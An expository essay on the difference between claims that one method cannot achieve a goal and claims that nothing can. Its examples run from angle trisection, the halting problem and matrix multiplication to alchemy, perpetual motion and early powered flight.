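# Operation-bounded and impossibility claims about machine intelligence, and what each rules out

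## Two meanings of "it cannot be done"

An impossibility claim is the claim that no means can bring about a certain result. An operation-bounded claim is the narrower claim that one named method, device or kind of operation cannot bring it about on its own. Writers use "it cannot be done" for both, so readers often have to work out from context which one is meant. This difficulty is common in arguments about machine intelligence, where some critics have held that one kind of machine will never match people and others have held that no machine will. These positions need different evidence, and different discoveries would refute them. Neither kind of claim is inherently wiser, since some bounded claims have turned out false and mathematicians have proved some impossibility claims.

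### The logic of the two claims

The goal, written g, is the result that someone says is out of reach, together with its standard of success. "Multiply two matrices" is not yet a goal in this sense. One must add whether the answer has to be exact, whether the method has to work for every matrix or only for most, and how many steps it may take. Let M be the set of all means, that is, every way of bringing a goal about, including ways that nobody has thought of. Let O be the means confined to some named operation, so that O is a part of M. And let A(m,g) stand for "the means m achieves the goal g". The two claims are then:

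- Operation-bounded claim: ∀m∈O ¬A(m,g). No means in O achieves g.
- Impossibility claim: ∀m∈M ¬A(m,g). No means at all achieves g.

The impossibility claim entails the bounded one, because everything in O is also in M. The converse fails whenever something in M but outside O can do the task. For example, nobody can reach the roof of a house by jumping, but a ladder makes it possible.

Getting from the bounded claim to the impossibility claim requires a further premise, the exhaustiveness premise. Its strong form is that O contains all the means there are. A weaker form is enough, namely that if any means in M achieves g, then some means in O does too. Suppose the weaker form holds and some means achieves g. Then some means in O achieves g, which contradicts the bounded claim. So no means achieves g.

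The weaker form can make the argument circular. If the bounded claim is true, the premise, taken for g alone, is true exactly when the impossibility claim is. Someone whose only ground for the premise is that nothing outside O reaches g has therefore assumed the conclusion. The premise supports the impossibility claim only when it rests on grounds that do not mention g, such as a general reason to think that members of O can imitate every other means.

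| Discovery | Bounded claim | Impossibility claim |
|---|---|---|
| A means in O achieves g | false | false |
| A means outside O achieves g | unaffected | false |
| A proof that nothing in O achieves g | true | still open |
| A proof that nothing in M achieves g | true | true |

Here, a claim rules out an outcome if the two are incompatible. A true bounded claim rules out only success by members of O. It may make success by other routes look less likely, or discourage people from trying them, but somebody could still succeed by one of those routes the next day.

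"No known means" differs from both claims because it concerns the methods people have at a certain date. If somebody later finds a new method, the statement goes out of date but remains true of the earlier date. Known methods need have nothing in common except that somebody thought of them, so there is usually no shared feature from which to prove a limit. The step from "none known" to "none possible" is inductive, and its strength depends on how hard and how widely people looked. If every attempt was a variation on one operation, the failures are evidence about that operation but provide little evidence about the rest of M. A mathematician may even prove that a method exists without being able to write one down.

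A change of goal can also be mistaken for a change of means. If one person denies that O achieves g, another cannot refute the denial by using O to achieve an easier goal. A subtler problem arises when the description of the goal includes the tools. If the goal is "draw the figure with a compass", anyone who uses another instrument fails by definition. This rewording turns a bounded claim about compasses into an impossibility claim that rules out no more than the original did. It is safer to specify the tools only in O.

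### What "can" holds fixed

The two meanings are easy to confuse because both use the word "can". In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) imagined a time traveller, Tim, who waits with a loaded rifle in 1921 while his hated grandfather walks towards him. Tim can kill his grandfather, since he has the weapon, the training and a clear line of fire. But he also cannot, since his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis held that both statements are true. On his account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is "compossible", or jointly possible, with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are.

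The essay's everyday example is speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, if the only facts that count are those about his own larynx and nervous system. He can't if his lack of training in the language also counts.

The more facts we hold fixed, the fewer things are possible. A bounded claim is about what can be done with a fixed set of tools. An impossibility claim is about what can be done with any tools, so the only facts held fixed are those that no choice of tools could alter, such as the laws of arithmetic or physics. Lewis allowed a speaker to choose either the wider or the narrower set of facts, but not to switch between them within one argument. Someone makes that switch when they prove that something cannot be done with a fixed set of tools and then conclude that it will never be done with any tools.

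Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compossible" to mean logically compatible, and points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, since a person could wake up fluent one morning without contradiction. The objection seems right on that reading, so the account needs a repair. The natural one is to include the laws of nature, or at least the regularities of how people acquire languages, among the facts held fixed. Reliance on laws of nature also distinguishes a "cannot" about physical apparatus from a mathematical one, which can rest on definitions and axioms alone. Anyone who doubts those laws therefore has a reason to doubt the physical claim.

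### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into exactly three equal parts, in finitely many steps, with their standard tools, a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Nobody found a construction in some two thousand years, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none is possible with those tools.

One stubborn angle is enough for the proof, and 60° will do. An equilateral triangle supplies the angle, so to trisect it is to construct 20°, and that is possible exactly when one can construct a line of length cos 20° from a line of length 1. For every angle θ, cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. Put θ = 20° and x = cos 20°. Since cos 60° = 1/2, the identity becomes 4x³ − 3x = 1/2, or

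8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that has the number as a root. The degree of √2, for example, is 2. The degree of cos 20° would be less than 3 only if the cubic split into factors of lower degree with rational coefficients. One factor would then be linear, so the cubic would have a rational root, meaning a whole number or a fraction. Substituting y = 2x turns the equation into y³ − 3y − 1 = 0. Any rational root of this equation must be a whole number that divides 1, so the only candidates are 1 and −1. The left side equals −3 when y = 1 and 1 when y = −1, so neither is a root, and the degree of cos 20° is 3.

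Each new point in a compass-and-straightedge construction lies where two lines, a line and a circle, or two circles meet. Lines have linear equations and circles have quadratic ones, so finding the new point's coordinates requires solving at most a quadratic equation whose coefficients are numbers already constructed. Each step therefore either stays within the existing number system or adds a square root to it. Each new square root doubles the count of basic numbers needed to express the whole system with rational coefficients. Numbers of the form a + b√2, with a and b rational, combine two basic numbers, 1 and √2, and further square roots raise the count to four, then eight. After k additions the count is 2ᵏ. By a standard theorem of algebra, the degree of any number in the system divides this count. Compass and straightedge can therefore reach only numbers whose degree is a power of 2,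 which excludes numbers of degree 3.

The argument covers every construction with these tools, including ones with a million steps that nobody has ever tried. It does not apply to other instruments, and adding two marks to the ruler is enough to make trisection possible. The following construction is traditionally attributed to Archimedes. Draw a circle with centre P and radius r, and let A and B be points on it such that APB is the angle to trisect. Extend the line AP beyond P. Set the marks on the ruler a distance r apart, keep the ruler's edge on B, and slide it until one mark lies on the extended line, at a point S, while the other lies on the circle, at a point T between S and B. The angle at S is one third of APB.

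The lengths ST, TP and PB all equal r. Call the angle at S α. Triangle STP has two equal sides, so its angle at P is also α, and the exterior angle PTB is 2α. Triangle TPB also has two equal sides, so its angle at B is 2α. APB is an exterior angle of triangle SPB, so it equals the sum of the angles at S and B, which is 3α. The sliding step solves a cubic equation, which no compass can do.

Unlike the marked ruler, which changes the tools, some other successes use the original tools but change the goal. Anyone can trisect 90° with the original tools by bisecting the angle of an equilateral triangle to get 30° (cos 30° is √3/2, a number of degree 2). Wantzel's theorem rules out a construction that works for every angle, and for some particular angles, including 60°, it rules out any construction. The original tools can also come as close to a third as one likes. Two bisections give a quarter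 of an angle, and the sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … approaches 1/3. For 60°, the first four terms give about 19.92°, and after ten terms the error is about a fifty-thousandth of a degree. That is accurate enough for a draughtsman, but it is no evidence against the theorem, because the original goal was an exact division.

### Deciding whether a program halts

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no program can correctly determine, in finite time, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input.

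Suppose that H is such a program, and write H(p,x) for its answer about program p on input x. We can use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D first runs H(p,p) to get H's answer on whether p halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping at once if the answer is "runs forever". Now consider D running on its own text. If D halts, H must have answered "runs forever", and if D runs forever, H must have answered "halts". H is wrong either way, so no such program exists. For every candidate H, the proof also supplies a case on which it fails, which is the corresponding D run on its own text.

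Strictly, this is a bounded result. O is the set of programs for a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. The usual conclusion, that no method of any kind decides halting, also needs the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever can be computed by following a definite procedure. The thesis is an exhaustiveness premise of the weaker form. A clerk with pencil and paper is not a Turing machine, but according to the thesis some Turing machine can compute whatever the clerk can.

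The thesis is not a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal notion and a proof would need a formal one. But it avoids the trap described earlier, since its support does not come from the halting problem. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others proposed very different definitions of computability, and all of them turned out to define the same set of functions. Nobody has since described a definite procedure that computes a function outside that set. A Turing machine can even compute anything a quantum computer can, though perhaps far more slowly. The thesis does not cover anything that is not a definite procedure, such as an imaginary device that completes infinitely many steps in one minute. Ruling out that device requires a claim about physics, which Turing's proof does not contain.

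The other limit lies in the goal. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it doesn't rule out determining whether a particular program halts. It is easy to see that a program that prints the number 1 and stops will halt, and that one that only repeats a step will not. Other programs are very hard to judge, but people may still manage it eventually. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and stop when it finds one. For a long time nobody knew whether such a program would halt. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the help of the company's AI, a result that Aaronson (2026) mentioned a few days later in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The proof shows that the program runs forever, which Turing's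 theorem never ruled out discovering.

Small changes to the goal also make it achievable. To decide whether a program halts within a million steps, one can simply run it for that many steps. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be right every time it answers yes or no. Such tools are useful to programmers and compatible with the theorem.

### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which researchers have proved both sorts of result about almost the same goal. A matrix here is a square grid of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81. The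 exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that methods can approach. It is at least 2, because any method has to produce n² outputs, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

From the late 1980s the records came from the "laser method", which *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) describes. The method starts from an identity, due to Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, that gives an efficient way to compute six small matrix products at once. These products share variables, so they are not yet useful separately. The method multiplies the whole group by itself many times, then sets some of the variables to zero so that the remaining products no longer overlap, which gives an algorithm for large matrices. In 1990 this gave an exponent of 2.3755. Later researchers applied the method to the 4th, 8th, 16th and 32nd powers of the identity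 and reached 2.3730, 2.3728642, 2.3728640 and 2.3728639.

That sequence suggested a floor, and Ambainis and colleagues proved that there was one. They showed that this exact approach cannot give an exponent of 2.3725, however often one squares the identity. They also showed that a wide class of variants, which allow any power and more freedom to merge parts of the bundle, cannot reach 2.3078. (This second figure is for the version of the identity that the record-holders of the time had used; the identity has an adjustable parameter, and the proved limit varies with it.) So none of these approaches could have established that ω is 2, but whether it is 2 remained open.

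Even the lower of the two limits turned out to be well above the true value, and the higher one, 2.3725, did not remain a practical obstacle for the laser method. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) reports that researchers who changed the method brought the exponent down to 2.371339. This does not contradict the higher limit, which applied to the exact approach of the earlier papers.

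Then, in early October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which can be done with unusually few multiplications. The schoolbook method takes ab multiplications to multiply a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients. But the product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, and one can recover them from its values at that many points, each of which takes one multiplication.

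Amanov and colleagues explain why the older barriers did not rule out OpenAI's proof. By 2021 other researchers had extended the 2014 result to algorithms built from any one fixed starting object, or "tensor". The height of the barrier depends on how many independent multiplications it takes to build the tensor compared with how many can be recovered from it. The greater the loss, the higher the barrier. OpenAI's proof uses an infinite family of tensors, one for every size a of polynomial, and the loss shrinks as a grows. By the paper's formula, the barrier is at most about 2.56 for a = 10, 2.20 for a = 1,000 and 2.10 for a = 1,000,000. It continues to fall towards 2, and a barrier of 2 rules nothing out.

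The October proof also shows that a method can be proved possible before it is known. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, describes the argument as non-constructive, meaning that it proves that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist but does not provide them. Later that month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit recursive algorithm.

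Amanov and colleagues showed that the new approach could not bring the exponent below 9/4. They listed the five ingredients of the proof and the four rules for combining them, then constructed a function that assigns a number to every object involved. The function satisfies inequalities that no permitted step can break. It assigns r to a set of r independent multiplications and n^(9/4) to the multiplication of n-by-n matrices, so any derivation from these ingredients that r multiplications are enough must have r at least as large as n^(9/4). A new ingredient can help only if it violates one of the inequalities. On 22 October, "not below 9/4" was therefore an operation-bounded claim. They said they did not know whether 9/4 was the true exponent.

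On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, of a lower bound, which makes ω exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, calls the October finding "a barrier for the method, not a lower bound for all algorithms". The number stayed the same, but it now applied to every arithmetic circuit, that is, every fixed sequence of arithmetic operations on the entries, rather than only to five ingredients.

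The proof, as Maier outlines it, works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. This would make the networks smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem. The paper also gives a lower bound for each size of matrix of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion. A computer has checked the theorem about the exponent in the proof language Lean. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt that proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

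Specialists had mostly been wrong about the answer. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, and admits he doubted them without a strong argument for the opposite view. He was more surprised that anyone, or anything, could prove a lower bound above 2, which had seemed hardly easier than proving P ≠ NP, the central problem of the field. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they must cover every possible method, including those nobody has imagined, while an upper bound needs only one method that works.

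"Every method" still has a definition, though. The Lean version covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, counting each operation as one unit, and that give the exact product as an algebraic identity. It leaves out division, but Maier notes that Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. Other operations do make a difference. Suppose that the entries are whole numbers and that a program may also read off the digits of a number. It can then pack a whole row of the first matrix into one very long number, with zeros as spacers, and a whole column of the second into another, in reverse order. The product of the two long numbers contains the desired entry as a block of digits in the middle, so about n² multiplications are enough for the whole matrix. This saves no time in practice, because a real computer takes a long time to multiply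 such enormous numbers. But the number of operations falls below n^(9/4), which is possible because the theorem does not cover reading digits. Applying the theorem to every conceivable way of multiplying matrices on a computer would again require an exhaustiveness premise.

The two kinds of theorem have opposite implications for someone seeking a lower exponent. The 2014 result was a reason to move on from the existing forms of the laser method and try something else, and those who did so succeeded. After November 2026, there is no lower exponent left to find, at least among arithmetic circuits. Other work remains. The exponent ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal on actual machines, and Maier points out that the many graph algorithms that rely on matrix multiplication may yet have faster replacements that do not use it.

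## Lead into gold and perpetual motion

A law of nature that limits physical machinery may apply to one kind of process or to every kind. For centuries, alchemists failed to turn cheap metals into gold, and inventors failed to build machines that would run forever without fuel. The alchemists were using the wrong kind of operation, and physicists have since made gold with another. No kind of operation will produce a perpetual motion machine unless the best-tested laws in physics are wrong.

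### Why chemistry cannot make gold

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared researchers in artificial intelligence to alchemists. *Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) traces the alchemists' quest back at least to Zosimos of Panopolis, around 300 CE, and lists Isaac Newton among alchemy's practitioners. The alchemists had reason to hope they could turn lead into gold, because they thought metals were compounds, and compounds can be changed into one another in a laboratory, as Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?: Lead Can Be Turned into Gold* explains.

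Lead and gold are in fact elements. An atom has a tiny nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons around it, and the number of protons determines the element: 79 for gold, 80 for mercury, 82 for lead and 83 for bismuth. Isotopes of an element differ in their number of neutrons. Gold has only one stable isotope, gold-197.

A chemical reaction rearranges electrons, which takes or releases a few electronvolts per atom (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt). The particles in a furnace at 1,500 °C have on average only about a fifth of an electronvolt each. Changing a nucleus usually takes millions of electronvolts. For example, a neutron needs 6 to 9 million to knock another neutron out of almost any nucleus, according to *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025). Chemistry falls short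 by a factor of about a million. A bigger furnace or a longer boil makes no difference, because a single collision has to supply all the energy.

The argument covers every chemical reaction, including those nobody has tried, so the bounded claim is true. Some nineteenth-century scientists went further. In 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell told an audience in Bradford that no process in nature had ever altered the smallest particles of matter. This impossibility claim relied on the exhaustiveness premise that no natural process was stronger than those already known. Nobody had seen an atom change, but everyone who had tried to change one had used heat, acids or electric currents, all of which act on the electrons.

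### From thorium to the Large Hadron Collider

The premise failed within thirty years. In 1901 and 1902, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, found that thorium, a radioactive metal, gave off a radioactive gas as unreactive as argon. They also used ordinary chemistry to separate a tiny residue, "thorium X", which contained most of the radioactivity. The residue lost half its activity in about four days, and the purified thorium recovered its own at the same rate. Thorium was evidently turning into other elements continuously and spontaneously. Phin (1905) still put transmutation in the chapter after perpetual motion in *The Seven Follies of Science*, which opens with squaring the circle.

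Rutherford reported the first artificial change of one element into another in 1919. He sent alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, from a radioactive source through nitrogen gas and saw flashes on a screen too far away for the alpha particles to reach. The flashes came from protons, which are hydrogen nuclei. Patrick Blackett later photographed the process, in which a nitrogen nucleus absorbs an alpha particle, throws out a proton and becomes oxygen. He found only eight cases among some 400,000 tracks.

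Artificial gold came next, at first only in radioactive forms. According to the magazine Discover, the physicist Edwin McMillan made some in 1937 with a beam from an early cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator. In 1941 a Harvard team reported making gold from mercury. The National Nuclear Data Center's *197Hg* describes how they used a cyclotron to produce fast neutrons and aimed these at a mercury target. A neutron that knocks one proton out of a mercury nucleus turns it into gold. The team obtained only traces of radioactive gold.

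At Berkeley, Aleklett, Morrissey and colleagues fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth foils (*The Energy Dependence of 209Bi Fragmentation in Relativistic Nuclear Collisions*, 1980). Some collisions removed four protons and several neutrons from a bismuth nucleus, leaving gold. The team measured isotopes from gold-190 to gold-199 by their radiation. The collisions presumably also made some gold-197, but it is stable and gives off no radiation, so the team could not confirm it. The paper's figures for beam, target and yield imply a few billion gold atoms in all, or roughly a trillionth of a gram.

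The most recent measurement starts with lead, as the alchemists wished. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, accelerates lead nuclei to almost the speed of light. When two nuclei narrowly miss each other, each one's electric field hits the other as a brief pulse of light, which can knock out a few protons and neutrons. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. The ALICE Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's experiments, counted the escaping particles with detectors 112.5 metres from the collision point (*Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, 2024). Near misses that released three protons were almost as common as actual collisions.

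The team inferred the gold from the protons rather than detecting it directly, using a computer model in which the loss of three protons generally leaves a single gold nucleus. The result appeared in a journal in 2025. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the collider makes up to 89,000 gold nuclei a second at ALICE, and its four main experiments made about 86 billion between 2015 and 2018, or 29 trillionths of a gram. Each nucleus hit the beam pipe or another part of the machine and broke up within a fraction of a second. Very few were ordinary gold, since that requires a lead nucleus to lose exactly eight neutrons as well as the three protons. An older CERN accelerator had already turned lead into gold between 2002 and 2004 (Gibney, 2025).

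### Making gold at a profit

Most people who wanted to make gold also wanted to get rich, which is a different goal. At Berkeley the beam cost about $5,000 an hour, and the bismuth experiment took about a day. Glenn Seaborg, the senior member of the team, told a reporter that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce, when the market price was about $560. If the yield was a trillionth of a gram, even that estimate was too low. At CERN, making gold would lose money even if the beam were free, because the isotopically pure lead in the ion source costs more by weight than gold, as Jowett points out. Berkeley physicists did once make what Time magazine called "a scientific profit" from the reverse process, turning gold into mercury-198, which was valuable as a standard for measuring length.

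David Morrissey, another member of the bismuth team, told Scientific American that the expense "will always far exceed the output of gold atoms". That is surely right for particle accelerators, because they handle so few nuclei at a time. But "always" also covers other methods, and there is now a serious proposal that does not use an accelerator.

Rutkowski and colleagues at Marathon Fusion want to make gold in a power plant that fuses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make at most one new tritium nucleus when it strikes lithium-6. Some neutrons always get lost, so designers need a layer of material that turns one fast neutron into two slower ones. They usually choose beryllium, lead or lithium. Mercury-198 would also work, and it becomes mercury-197 after losing a neutron, which then decays into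 stable gold with a half-life of about 64 hours. The reaction needs neutrons with an energy of about 9 million electronvolts. Fission reactors produce hardly any that fast, but deuterium-tritium fusion releases them at 14 million.

In the company's simulations, a plant with a heat output of one gigawatt makes about two tonnes of gold a year. At the paper's prices, the gold is worth more than $200 million, compared with about $175 million for the electricity. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) gives a higher estimate, in which gold triples the plant's revenue. The physics of the reaction is not in doubt. Profitable gold is still out of reach because nobody has yet built the power plant, but no known law rules it out.

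### Why nobody needs to inspect a perpetual motion machine

A perpetual motion machine here means one that does useful work forever with no supply of energy, or with none except the warmth of its surroundings. The overbalanced wheel has been a favourite design since the twelfth century. Its hinged weights swing outwards on the descending side and inwards on the rising side, so the descending side always seems to have more leverage. But that side also has fewer weights at any moment, and the two effects cancel out. Inventors have replaced the hinged weights with rolling balls and tubes of mercury, and each variation makes the mistake a little harder to find.

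Two laws of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, make it unnecessary to look for the mistake:

- First law: nothing creates or destroys energy. It only moves from place to place or changes form.
- Second law: heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well. Equivalently, no machine that works in cycles can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work, with no other effect.

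Suppose an inventor has a locked box with a shaft sticking out of it, and promises that it will grind corn forever without fuel. If the machine works in cycles, its parts return to where they started at the end of each cycle, and it contains as much energy as before. Any work that came out must have been matched by energy that went in, so without an energy input the box can do no work, whatever is inside it. If it contains a hidden battery, it may run for a while, but not forever. If the inventor says that it draws heat from the room, that satisfies the first law of thermodynamics, but the second law rules it out if the whole room is at one temperature.

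Physicists have rejected designs before knowing what was wrong with them. In 1900 Gabriel Lippmann discussed a tiny wheel that gas molecules strike at random, with a ratchet that lets it turn in only one direction. It looks as though it could lift a weight using only the heat of the gas. Marian Smoluchowski explained the flaw in 1912. The catch of the ratchet is subject to the same random jostling, so it sometimes lifts and lets the wheel slip back. In the twelve years between, physicists did not believe the wheel would work, but they could not say how it would fail.

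Some devices run for years without winding, such as clocks powered by changes in air pressure. Their energy comes from outside, so they achieve a different goal from perpetual motion.

The best-known refusal to examine such machines is older than the laws. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining attempts to square the circle, or construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, writes that the ban also covered angle trisection and perpetual motion, though the minute of 3 May names only the circle. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the circle since 1686, and the one that finally prompted the ban was by a duke's valet who believed that the square root of a quantity was an eighth of it. The Academy published four reasons for refusing papers on the circle. Three were practical: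 seventy years' experience had shown that criticism did not discourage the people who sent papers, a false rumour of a government prize kept them coming, and the obsession was ruining families. The fourth was mathematical but was not a proof, and the Academy had conceded in its memoirs in 1701 that geometers lacked one.

So the Academy was deciding how to spend its time, based on good but incomplete evidence. All three refusals turned out to be justified, but in different senses. Squaring the circle and trisecting the angle are impossible with only a compass and straightedge, while perpetual motion is impossible with any instruments.

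That difference comes from the exhaustiveness premise. The two laws apply to energy and heat in any mechanism, whereas a list of failed wheels, magnets and pumps would leave open whether a new design could work. Most of the evidence for the laws does not come from failed machines. In the 1840s, for instance, James Joule measured how much work it takes to warm a quantity of water, and got nearly the same answer whether he stirred the water, compressed air or drove an electric current. Energy conservation also has theoretical support. Emmy Noether proved in 1915 that it holds for any system whose behaviour a standard kind of equation describes, provided the laws of physics stay the same over time.

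The laws of thermodynamics are still conclusions from experience, so an experiment could in principle overturn them. Radioactivity briefly seemed as if it might. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat to melt its own weight of ice about every hour, with no visible fuel. The heat turned out to come from energy stored in the nuclei, which is used up over thousands of years. Radioactivity therefore refuted the claim that nothing can change an atom, but it did not violate the first law.

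### A limit on heat engines only

Thermodynamics also contains bounded limits. A heat engine, such as a steam engine, takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Call the heat taken in Qh and the heat released Qc, and let Th and Tc be the two temperatures, measured in kelvins from absolute zero. By the first law the work is W = Qh − Qc. The second law can be put in terms of entropy, a quantity whose total never falls. The hot body loses entropy Qh/Th and the cold one gains Qc/Tc, so Qc/Tc must be at least Qh/Th. It follows that

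W/Qh ≤ 1 − Tc/Th.

An engine running between 600 K and 300 K (327 °C and 27 °C) can convert at most 50% of the heat it absorbs to work, or 500 joules out of every 1,000.

The limit goes back to Carnot's *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du feu*, published in 1824, before either law had its modern form. Carnot's proofs rest on the absurdity of creating motive power or heat out of nothing, according to an early judgement quoted in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie (2018). In modern terms, a 60% engine working between these temperatures would take 1,000 joules from the hot body, do 600 joules of work and release 400 joules to the cold body. If 500 joules of that work drove an ideal 50% engine backwards, as a heat pump, the pump would take 500 joules of heat from the cold body and deliver 1,000 to the hot one. The hot body would be back where it started, and the two machines together would have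 turned 100 joules of heat from the cold body alone entirely into work, which the second law rules out. The argument applies whether the engine uses steam, air or something that nobody has thought of.

Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines. Burning two grams of hydrogen releases about 286 kilojoules of heat, and an engine working between 600 K and 300 K could turn at most 143 of them into work. A fuel cell combines the same hydrogen with oxygen without burning it. The hydrogen gives up electrons on one side of the cell, and they travel through a wire to the oxygen on the other side and can drive a motor on the way. The energy does not have to become heat first, so Carnot's formula does not apply. At 25 °C the theoretical maximum is about 237 kilojoules of electrical work, or 83%. Real cells often reach 40% to 60%.

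The second law still sets the 83% limit. Liquid water has less entropy than the gases that formed it, so the cell must release at least 49 kilojoules of heat to its surroundings to make up the difference. No one can build a perpetual motion machine by splitting the water and running the cell again, because splitting it at the same temperature takes at least 237 kilojoules of work, the most the cell could have supplied.

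## Powered flight and atomic energy

Carnot's argument covered every heat engine, but experts who judge a technology before anyone has built it usually lack an argument that general. The astronomer Simon Newcomb denied that known means could produce a practical flying machine, and Ernest Rutherford called power from atoms "moonshine". Both statements became famous. Read in full, both were operation-bounded claims, and only Newcomb's was false, although popular accounts treat them as the same kind of blunder.

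### Newcomb's demonstration

In September 1901 Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, argued that a machine able to carry even one man through the air at will would need "some new metal or some new force". He returned to the subject on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. His best-known sentence comes from a version that combines the two essays, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). There he held that "no possible combination" of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine in which people would fly long distances. He thought this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

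Newcomb did not rule out powered flight by unknown means. He wrote that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to make the earth repel matter, might make it possible. Scientists had recently discovered radium, and he thought only a bold prophet would set a limit to further discoveries. But he still excluded an enormous range of means, since he ruled out everything that anyone could build from what engineers already had.

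Newcomb's main argument was about size. Suppose a watchmaker builds a flying machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry a button. Doubling every dimension makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, because weight grows with the cube of length and area with the square. The larger machine may carry two or three buttons, but no more than four. If the doubling continues, the machine eventually becomes too heavy to lift itself. Newcomb saw the same law in nature, where flying animals range from insects up to the condor. The condor weighs much less than a man and was said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal.

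The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. For machines of one design and length l, S grows as l² and the weight as l³. At a fixed speed, lift per unit of weight therefore falls as 1/l, which is Newcomb's result. If the larger machine may fly faster, lift can still equal weight, provided that v² grows as l³/l², or l. A machine 100 times as long then has to fly ten times as fast. Drag is roughly a fixed fraction of weight for a given design, and power is drag times speed, so each kilogram also needs ten times the engine power. The law therefore imposes a maximum size only for a given engine, and engines were getting lighter for their power.

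Newcomb knew that lift depends on speed. He wrote that a slightly tilted plane could bear any weight if it moved fast enough, and that one ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. He objected that the pilot could never stop, because a machine that slowed down would fall. For the same reason he thought any engine failure "necessarily fatal". In both objections he overlooked gliding. An aeroplane without power can trade height for speed and descend gradually, and the pilot can delay the final slowing until just above the ground. Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s, and died after crashing in one of them.

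Newcomb's argument also has a logical gap, because the law does not cover every possible combination of known parts. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could avoid the law by changing the design as the machine grew. Newcomb agreed, and said that the law compared only machines built "on the same model throughout". He suggested that flight might join the trisection of the angle among the problems that people can never solve, although in the 1903 magazine text, which Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reproduces, he added that past experience did not make this a necessary conclusion. Wantzel had found a property of numbers that no sequence of steps with compass and straightedge could avoid, but Newcomb had no corresponding property for combinations of cloth, steel and engines.

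One of his predictions was out of date when he made it. In 1901 he wrote that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Five years earlier, one of Langley's steam-driven models, weighing about 11 kilograms, had flown roughly a kilometre.

### What the Wrights did

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, first worked on how to control an aircraft. They twisted the wings to keep it level, used a movable surface in front to raise or lower the nose, and later added a movable rudder. They tried the system on a kite in 1899 and then on gliders. When their 1901 glider produced far less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel about two metres long and tested roughly two hundred small model wings. They used the measurements to design their next glider, which they flew nearly a thousand times in the autumn of 1902.

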